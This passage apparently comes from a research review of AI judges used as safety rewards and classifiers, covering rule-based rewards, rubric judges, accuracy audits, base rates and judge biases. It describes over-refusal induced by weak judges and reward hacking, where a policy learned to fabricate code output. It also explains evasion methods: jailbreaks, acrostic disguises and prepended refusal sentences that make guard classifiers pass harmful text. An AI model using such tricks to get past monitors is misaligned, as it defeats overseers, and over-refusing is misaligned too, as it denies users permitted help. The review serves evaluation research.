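| Judgmental refusal | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −0.98 | 1.02 | −0.94 |

With the original weights, the good refusal beats the judgmental one, but it barely beats the malware, because the helpfulness model likes the malware so much. Tripling the weights puts all three in the right order. The right size for the weights thus depends on the helpfulness model, so the team fits them to data by minimizing a hinge loss. For a response a that should rank above a response b, the loss is

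max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero when a scores at least 1 higher than b. In the example, the good refusal and the malware give a loss of 1 + 1.02 − 1.05 = 0.97 with the original weights and zero with the tripled ones. The average loss over all three pairs falls from 0.98 to 0.13. The remaining loss comes from the judgmental refusal, which scores only 0.62 higher than the malware.

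The training data for the weights is synthetic. For each prompt that calls for a hard refusal, a helpful-only model writes one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the disallowed content. About 300 prompts per category are enough, and the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. With the hand-picked weights, a medium-sized policy gave an ideally worded refusal to 2.9% of the requests that called for one. Multiplying those weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and using the fitted weights instead raised it to 76.7%.

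### How accurate the judge was

The method still needs some human labels. Researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 synthetic responses. Of these, 268 were responses to requests the policy should answer, 132 to requests it should hard-refuse, and 118 to requests it should soft-refuse. The researchers used the labels to measure the judge's accuracy and to revise its prompts by hand.

Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. The last three columns of the table give a different measure, the share of comparisons in which the reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

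| Judge's training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest judge was less accurate than chance on the propositions, yet its reward ranked hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time. The fitting probably explains this, because it can give a negative weight to a question the judge tends to get wrong, which makes those answers useful.

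The figures for the largest judge probably overstate its reliability somewhat. The researchers measured its accuracy on the same labelled set they used to tune the prompts. They measured its ranking errors on synthetic responses they had already filtered with the rules, so responses that confused the judge were less likely to be in the test. A policy in training writes whatever earns reward, and some of its responses will be less clear-cut than the ones in the test.

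The mean also hides large differences between propositions. The largest judge was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request.

The most important proposition for judging harm is whether the response contains disallowed content. The smallest judge was right about this 7.4% of the time, and the next smallest was right 92.5% of the time. These figures add up to almost 100%, which is what we'd expect if about 7.4% of the responses contained disallowed content, the smallest judge nearly always answered yes, and the next smallest nearly always answered no.

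The largest judge's score of 96.9% is much less impressive if answering "no" every time would score about 92.5%. In that case, the judge could have missed anywhere from none of the harmful responses to about four in ten, depending on how many of its errors (3.1% of responses) were harmless responses marked as harmful. According to *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of how to validate a safety judge before training with it, high average accuracy can also hide whole groups of attacks that a judge confidently labels safe.

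### What the rules did to the policy

Mu and colleagues trained three large policies and compared their responses to 353 prompts. Researchers on the team, who knew the policies well, evaluated the responses without seeing which model had written each one.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
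| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the disallowed content with almost no increase in over-refusal. Training on human data removed all of it but made the policy refuse about one in seven safe requests. Which policy is better depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with an unnecessary refusal. Mu and colleagues weight the two measures equally in a combined score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human data. A developer worried about weapons advice might well choose the policy trained on human data, because it produced no disallowed content.

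The reported margins of error imply that the 97.3% safety figure covers all 353 prompts, only 70 of which called for a hard refusal. That would mean the policy trained with rules produced about ten responses with disallowed content, which is a lot if most of them answered those 70 requests.

The team also ran larger automatic evaluations, but notes a problem with using the same propositions to compute the training reward and to evaluate the result. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the policy can learn to produce it and the evaluation will miss it too. The team used new prompts and left out the fitted weights in the evaluation, but acknowledges that the judge may still make the same errors there as in training.

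Its results on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations varied with the judge. Judged by the team's own propositions, the rules raised the share of safe responses from 69.3% to 96.0%. Judged by Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta that played no part in the reward, the share rose from 85.7% to 95.2%. The improvement was clear under both judges, but nearly three times as large under the one that shared the training rules. The difference could come from errors that this judge shared with the reward, or from Llama Guard 2's own standard of harm.

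Another experiment varied the size of the judge while keeping a medium-sized policy. Safety stayed about the same, but smaller judges produced policies that refused more safe requests, probably because refusing was the more dependable way to earn reward. The smallest judge's reward misranked responses in about 5% of comparisons when the right response was a hard refusal and 33% when it was to answer. A developer who tested only for harmful output would not have noticed that this judge was bad.

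Adding the rules to an overcautious preference model trained on human safety data also cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. When the team reduced the human safety data to 518 responses, the number it had labelled for the rules, the resulting policy did worse on both safety and over-refusal than the policy trained with the rules. This comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

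*Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight and amplify a judge's biases.

### Judges that read the whole specification

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI later gave its judge the written safety specification when training its o-series reasoning models. A reasoning model first answers safety prompts with the relevant specification included in the prompt. A judge with access to the same specification filters these answers, and the model being trained learns from the remaining ones without seeing the specification in its prompt. The same judge supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, so if it misreads a rule, the error can affect both the training examples and the reward.

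This seems to go against the earlier finding that judges do better on narrow questions. Reasoning models may have changed that because they can work through a long policy step by step, but the announcement doesn't compare the two designs. OpenAI reports that o1, the resulting model, was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get round its rules and at answering safe prompts, but doesn't report how often the judge's scores match a person's.

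For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues kept the written specification, but their safety score allows intermediate values for borderline or minor violations. The judge sees only the prompt and the final answer, so training does not directly reward or penalize the policy's private reasoning.

OpenAI also had three to five human reviewers compare responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. The automatic grader had also found GPT-5 safer. This is useful evidence that the training worked, but a grader can rank two models correctly while misjudging many individual responses. The main text doesn't report how often the grader and the reviewers agreed on the same response. That figure would also be hard to interpret, because the reviewers used their own judgment of what was safe and never saw OpenAI's policy.

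### Rubrics for safety

Many developers now call their written criteria a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension such as correctness or safety, sometimes with a description of each level of performance. Rubrics are ordinary text, so a criterion can be ambiguous, which can make the reward unreliable even if the judge is good.

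*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a judge to grade from 1 to 5 how far a text fulfils a harmful request. A refusal or a harmless reinterpretation gets 1, partial help that nobody could directly act on gets 3, and complete, usable instructions get 5. This is much more specific than a scale from awful to perfect. But the prompt states that every request is harmful, and a bare refusal gets the same grade as a useful safe alternative. Used alone as a reward, this rubric wouldn't train the policy to be helpful.

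Two papers offer evidence that detailed criteria help. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that a judge's scores agreed significantly better with human scores when the judge had explicit scoring guidelines. *RUBAS* (2026) trained agents, which are models that act through software tools, using a rubric that covers the choice of tool, the details passed to it, the final response and its helpfulness. It compared this rubric with two coarser rewards, a guard classifier's verdict and a simple check for a refusal or a tool call. On one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training failed with both coarser rewards, producing a policy that repeated itself or didn't call tools, but it didn't fail with the rubric. This suggests that a rubric gives the policy more to learn from, although it doesn't establish that the judge applied the rubric correctly.

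Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a reward that combines a preference model trained on human comparisons with a "Critic", a prompted model that grades responses against rubrics. The report's account of safety training doesn't give the Critic's accuracy. It does say that staff reviewed the content behind the worse scores in the automatic safety evaluations and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That is reassuring about the responses the evaluations flagged, but the review couldn't reveal harms they missed.

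The judge in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a guard classifier. The report gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on seven sets of labelled responses. Under the stricter of its two settings, the version used as the judge scored from 69.8 to 92.7 across the sets. The team attributes some of this variation to the sets' different definitions of "unsafe".

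The team also trained a policy, Qwen3-4B, using such a judge as the whole reward. The policy earned 1 if the classifier passed both its reasoning and its answer, and 0 otherwise. With thinking mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second version of the reward added a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for unsafe content, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. False alarms could still teach the policy to over-refuse, because a safe answer wrongly flagged as unsafe earns at most −10, while a refusal can earn −5.

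The team measured the policy's safety with two other judges, to avoid testing it with the same judge that rewarded it. WildGuard, another guard classifier, rated 98.1% of the second version's responses safe, and Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model, rated 86.5% safe.

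## How often judges agree with people about harm

Safety rates for the same policy differed by nearly 12 points between WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, but the rates don't show which judge was closer to what people would say. Several recent studies have compared safety judges with reference labels, and their results range from 93% agreement to no better than guessing. Much of that range seems to come from which responses the researchers tested and what they counted as harm.

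### An audit with near-chance results

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some attempts used the request as written, and others used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as adding an optimized string of characters or having a second model reword the prompt. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

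Four guard classifiers from 2024 then judged a subset of 2,746 responses. Half were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Accuracy also varied with the type of attack and the topic, and no attack was hardest for every model.

JailJudge, one of the four classifiers, was also poor at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, so a badly placed cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" can't explain these results. Schwinn and colleagues report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and was lowest for the attack that uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts.

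Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them made the same mistake. A majority vote among these judges would therefore repeat many of their errors. The team released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at least three of the four judges misjudged. To find out whether such responses would also mislead a new judge, they held out each judge in turn and measured its accuracy on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Accuracy fell as low as 17%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed at its usual level, a little above 50%.

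### What the selection does to the figure

The audit team labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of labelling, since most attacks fail, but it removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The audit therefore doesn't show that safety judges are wrong half the time on ordinary traffic.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 responses and correctly labels 99% of the 900 plain refusals and 54% of the 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. Its accuracy is 94.5% on the whole set but 54% by the audit's method, which counts only the flagged responses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit also can't measure how much harm the judges miss among them.

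The paper's summary of its labels probably has two percentages swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts work out to 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The paper also says that responses become rarer as the ratings rise from harmless to harmful, which fits the counts. If so, nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the human labels.

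The team also released ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% or 53% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labels. A policy in training would also get requests like the other 59, on which the judges were less accurate.

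### Refusals are easy and empty answers are hard

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can rank responses to the same prompt. The study counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful to someone pursuing the harmful aim. Telling a would-be bomber to fill a bottle with water fails the last condition. For each of about 270 harmful prompts, the team assembled four harmful responses and eight harmless ones: a refusal, a warning, a redirection to something legal, three answers to unrelated harmful prompts, a repetition of the prompt, and an empty affirmation such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it.

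A judge gets credit against a safe response only if it gives all four harmful responses higher harm scores. Using four published judge prompts, GPT-4o did this 93% to 99% of the time when the safe response was a refusal, warning or redirection. When the safe response was an empty affirmation, which promises help but gives none, GPT-4o earned between 0.09 and 0.63, depending on the prompt. Tying every time would earn 0.5. One prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to treat empty affirmations as safe, but it still gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. For a request for ways to steal a neighbour's puppy, the same judge gave 0.67 to a response that listed actual methods and 1.0 to one that only promised a guide.

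Judges rated irrelevant answers as harmful mainly when the prompt was vague. One prompt used a scale from 1 to 5 but barely covered relevance in its lower grades. The highest-scoring of the three irrelevant answers averaged 4.4 under this prompt, while harmful answers that began with a refusal averaged 4.0. StrongREJECT's prompt instructs the judge to treat an irrelevant answer as a refusal, and the equivalent average was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then wrote its own prompt based on the three conditions for harm. It gave the best overall result of any prompt, but scored only 0.68 on empty affirmations.

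The guard classifiers scored much lower, with WildGuard and HarmBench's classifier each at 0.58 on refusals. The strict scoring rule explains some of this, since a classifier that catches 87% of harmful responses and misses at random would catch all four only 57% of the time. But some of the misses weren't random, because both classifiers often passed harmful content that a jailbreak had presented as a negative example for educational purposes.

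### How much harm the judges catch

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measures precision and recall on a sample that includes responses judges would pass, which neither study discussed so far does. It uses 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, with the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference label.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
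| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% |

These figures imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would be right 55% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B was only slightly more accurate. It was usually right when it called a response harmful, but it missed 94% of the harmful responses.

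The comparison favours the classifier. HarmBench collected these labels to validate a classifier, and the three prompted judges are small models that few developers would now use to supply a reward. Gao also didn't tune the judges' prompt, so some of the low recall may come from its wording. The result is a good reason to distrust small general-purpose models as judges of harm, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

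The Chinese benchmark C-SafeQA is larger and harder. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 538 risky queries and disguised them in 21 ways to produce another 8,877. Four large Chinese models each answered every query, and seven guard classifiers judged the 37,660 responses. The table covers the disguised queries. Qwen3Guard appears twice because developers can count its middle category as either safe or unsafe.

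| Judge | Recall | Harmless responses flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle category unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle category safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
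| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% |

About 20% of these responses were unsafe, so a judge that labeled every response safe would be about 80% accurate. Six of the seven judges are between 80% and 84% accurate, but they catch anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly two thirds of the unsafe responses.

Recall fell sharply when the model was asked to write an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful message. The judges caught between 1% and 14% of these unsafe responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* suggests that spreading the message across lines hides the wording that classifiers detect, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

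Large models produced most of the reference labels in C-SafeQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each judged every response. When all three agreed, their verdict became the label, and experts inspected a random 20% of those cases. When they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 decided, and experts inspected 40% or 80% of the cases, depending on how badly the three had split. The benchmark therefore measures how closely small classifiers match large models, with people checking samples. If the large models all make the same mistake, a classifier that judges the response correctly will usually be marked wrong.

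### Why the results differ so much

Three of these studies tested HarmBench's classifier. It was 90% accurate in Gao's test and agreed with people 82.5% of the time in *HarmMetric Eval*, apparently on the same validation set. Neither study explains the difference, which could come from the prompt or from how each team handled the annotators' votes. The classifier was only 45% to 58% accurate in the conditions quoted from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested it on responses that another judge had already flagged rather than on a validation set.

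How researchers choose cases can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked four judges against human labels on 200 responses. Agreement was 93% for GPT-4o-mini, 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model. GPT-4o-mini had already called 100 of the responses safe and 100 unsafe, while people judged 112 unsafe. If its verdicts didn't change when the team scored it, its 14 errors were 13 harmful responses it called safe and one safe response it called unsafe. So 13% of the responses it passed were harmful, despite its 93% agreement with people overall.

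Studies also define harm differently. The labellers in the Coin Flip audit judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. *HarmMetric Eval* counts a response as harmful only if it would actually help with the harmful request. A confident but useless bomb recipe is harmful by the first standard but not the second, so a judge that gives it the same label in both studies will be wrong in one of them. C-SafeQA follows an internal company policy, under which a faithful translation of harmful text is also harmful. One query is a request for a Chinese translation of a French sentence to the effect that smoking is one of life's pleasures and talk of its dangers only creates panic. The reference label for the translation is "unsafe", but YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, as many people would.

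Giving the judge the right definition of safety may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, mostly general-purpose models. The tests mainly used user prompts, and the paper reports a similar pattern for responses. Removing the safety definition from the judge's instructions changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points. The researchers also tried changing the definition. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On one of the datasets, following the new definitions would have meant changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

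The judges seem to have understood the instructions, since most of them followed an absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, without error. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most likely, safety training gives a model a firm idea of what "unsafe" means, which often overrides the written policy. If so, high agreement with human labels may show only that the labellers' policy resembles the one the judge learned.

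Agreement also varies by topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess responses about violence and other overt harms, and responses that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two judges. Alpha for whether English responses were safe was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04 for advice and decisions. The judges still gave matching verdicts on the advice 74% of the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

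Agreement on overt harms was also lower in some languages, at 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. In one case Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe although it lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't say which judge or verdict was right, but judges that contradict each other this often can't all be accurate.

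Agreement on multilingual prompts is sometimes high. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on 185 responses to English, Chinese and mixed-language prompts. They judged whether each response gave operationally useful harmful content, which is probably easier than judging whether financial advice is safe. But larger judges also miss harmful responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten harmful responses that another judge had confidently passed.

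### How far human disagreement limits accuracy

Because some human labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators labelled 200 responses under the same guidelines and disagreed on 29 of them. Suppose each is right with probability q and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two equally accurate annotators agree on 85.5% of binary labels and make errors independently, each is right about 92% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one annotator's labels only 92% of the time, so a judge that scores 92% against that annotator could have made no errors at all. The limit is higher when labels are combined, since the majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 98% of the time. Independent errors are an optimistic assumption, though. If people tend to mislabel the same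 responses, their labels are less accurate than their agreement suggests, and extra annotators help less.

Some AI judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know where cultural norms apply, two annotators sorted 200 responses into appropriate, evasive and harmful with a kappa of 0.78. GPT-5.5's kappa with their final labels was 0.72. It did better at recognizing harmful responses (0.80) than evasive ones (0.62). *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two models grade 80 examples from 1 to 5. When they graded a model's written reasoning, pairs of people gave the same grade 81% of the time, and a model and a person did so 85% of the time.

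On samples like these, more accurate judges would barely improve the score, and better labels might matter more. But human disagreement can't explain the near-chance results. Almost half the labels in the Coin Flip audit would have to be wrong for a good judge to score near chance, and the team found 95% agreement in its own check.

### What happens when harm is rare

Most of these test sets contain a far higher share of harmful outputs than a policy normally produces. Even the risky queries in C-SafeQA, before they were disguised, led to unsafe responses only 0.9% to 3.4% of the time. At such low rates, a judge with good recall and a low false-alarm rate still mostly flags safe responses.

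Take 10,000 responses, of which 2% are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 200 harmful responses, it flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 harmless responses, it flags 490 and passes 9,310.

The judge raises 670 flags, and only 180 of them, or 27%, are right. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of responses that are harmful, r is recall and f is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. If half the responses were harmful, the same judge's flags would be right 95% of the time. To reach 90% precision when only 2% are harmful, it would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of harmless responses to 0.2%.

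Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. Its precision was 83.5% when 45% of the responses were harmful. By the same formula, its precision would be about 11% if only 2% were harmful and its error rates stayed the same. Its error rates would probably be lower on easier responses, but they would have to be much lower to keep precision high.

If its safe/unsafe verdict were the reward, this judge would penalize almost three times as many harmless responses as harmful ones. The ratio gets worse as training makes harmful responses rarer. Researchers who only want to measure a policy's safety can correct the overall rate for the judge's known errors, but that correction doesn't identify which of the 670 penalties were mistakes.

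### What carries over to comparing two responses

Most of these studies asked the judge for a verdict on one response at a time. *HarmMetric Eval* comes closest to the comparisons used in training because it ranks responses to the same prompt. Its results suggest that a capable prompted judge will nearly always choose correctly between a refusal and a harmful answer. Its test was also harder than a single comparison, because all four harmful responses had to score above the safe one.

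A preference model would also learn the judge's weakness on empty affirmations. The judge in the puppy example would label the response with working methods as the less harmful one, and the preference model would be trained on that label. The damage depends on how often the policy writes empty promises. The researchers created theirs by cutting a response off after its first sentence, and a policy that has already learned to follow instructions probably writes such responses less often.

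Precision and false-alarm rates don't transfer directly to comparisons between two responses. A comparison has no cut-off between safe and unsafe, so a judge that slightly overestimates the harm in every response can still rank two of them correctly. The base-rate problem applies to rewards based on a safe/unsafe verdict, like the one in the Qwen3Guard experiment, but not to comparisons, where errors on harmless pairs do little damage.

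The Coin Flip audit's implications for comparisons are less clear. JailJudge's AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 measures ranking, but it pools responses to different requests, so a judge can lose points by rating one topic as more alarming than another. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids that problem. But many training pairs contain no plain refusal, and the judge has to decide which of two cooperative answers reveals more harmful information. Those pairs resemble the audit's flagged responses more than they resemble ordinary traffic. That may partly explain why the judge in Lee and colleagues' study agreed with people on only about 70% of harmlessness comparisons, although the two responses in many of those pairs were also equally safe.

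Errors tied to a topic or a definition probably carry over in full from classifying responses to comparing them. If a judge classifies all financial advice as unsafe, it will prefer whichever response gives less of it. A judge that fails to apply an altered definition when classifying may also fail to apply an unusual principle when comparing. Developers could test this by asking the judge which response better fits a neutrally named category, without mentioning harm, and checking whether its preferences change.

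## How tone and style mislead a judge

Some of a judge's errors come from the wording of a response rather than its content. These errors do more damage in training when they follow a pattern, because random errors largely cancel out over many labels.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Say that well-informed people would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that the judge flips their choice at random a share e of the time. The judge then picks A in two cases: people choose A and the judge doesn't flip the choice, or people choose B and it does. The total probability is

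p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

| Share of choices flipped (e) | Judge's preference for A when p = 0.9 | Score gap the preference model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

A stays ahead as long as the judge flips fewer than half of the choices. But if it flips a fraction e of them, the label's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e. On close pairs, a developer then needs about three times as many comparisons when e is 0.2, and about 25 times as many when e is 0.4.

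*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for tasks such as maths and code where each answer is right or wrong. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

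### Consistent errors become part of the lesson

Suppose the judge assesses harm correctly but always adds 1 to the score of a response that apologises. This table uses made-up examples of the true score gap, which is positive when the apologetic response has the higher true score.

| Apologetic response | Other response | True gap | Judge's gap | Judge's preference for the apologetic response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
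| Refusal | Obviously harmful answer | 3.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Refusal | Careful, harmless answer | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Harmful answer | Same answer, no apology | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Harmful answer | Plain refusal | −3.0 | −2.0 | 12% |

The judge still ranks pairs correctly when one response is obviously better, but an apology decides the close pairs. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the judge gives apologies the same bonus every time. The preference model only learns more precisely that an apology is worth 1 point, and the policy can then raise its reward by apologising.

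Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker also rewarded any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, compared with 86% with the perfect checker. Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy to under 1%, because the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output.

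These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the rewarded feature and how much extra reward that feature earned. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict them. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in one format did little lasting damage, because the policy switched formats. False alarms about harm could be worse, because the easiest way for the policy to avoid them may be to refuse.

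### Apologies and other features unrelated to safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, looked for consistent errors of this kind in safety judges. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers collected responses from five models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs, half about child sexual abuse material. Eleven judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families then picked the safer response in each pair or marked it a tie.

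The researchers tested five features that shouldn't affect the verdict. In the tie test, the judge compared a response with a copy of itself with one feature added, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy minus the share in which it chose the original. In the win-rate test, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how far one model's win rate moved when they added the feature to all of its responses.

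| Feature | What changed | Tie test, range across judges | Win-rate test, range across judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | A stock apology and refusal before the unchanged response | −49 to 97 | −8 to 15 |
| Authority | A fake source | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Halo | A friendly closing offer of more help | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |
| Verbosity | A longer rewording with the same meaning | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
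| Position | The order of the two responses | −36 to 64 | −29 to 18 |

A positive number for position means the judge favoured the response shown first. The researchers averaged over both orders when they tested the other four features.

Apologies had the largest effect of those four. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, scoring 97% or 98% (the paper gives both figures), and GPT-4o scored 83%. Command R penalised apologies instead. The fake sources made most judges less likely to choose a copy, and longer wording made little difference.

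The 98% figure comes from comparing two copies that were identical except for the apology, so even a very slight preference for the apology could decide the verdict. When the responses really differed, an apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points, which is still a large shift for a sentence that leaves the harmful text unchanged. The test with identical copies also matters for training, because many training pairs are about equally safe, and a hard label would record even a slight preference as a clear win for the apology.

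By contrast, random errors in the same study nearly cancelled out. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs again, 5.7% of its verdicts changed, but the models' win rates moved by only half a point.

Checking a judge against human labels might not reveal its bias towards apologies. Safe responses in ordinary data often do apologise, so a judge that relies on apologies will often be right. The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of pairs. Command R Plus was among the least affected by every feature except position, yet it had the joint lowest agreement, at 62%, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo.

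Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers picked these models partly because some of their biases were opposite. The jury was less biased than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. Two of its three members had favoured apologies in the tie test. The researchers picked this jury using results from the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may be more or less biased.

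### Refusal language around harmful content

Guard classifiers have a similar weakness, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) identifies training data as a likely cause. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". Training on this data does little to teach a classifier that a response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

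In one study, researchers added stock refusal sentences to harmful responses and changed nothing else. WildGuard had caught 67% of the harmful responses in one test set. With the added sentences, it changed its verdict to "harmless" on 38% of the set, more than half of those it had caught. Adding sentences that didn't express a refusal changed its verdict on less than 1%. The refusal sentences changed the verdicts of the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on about 6% each.

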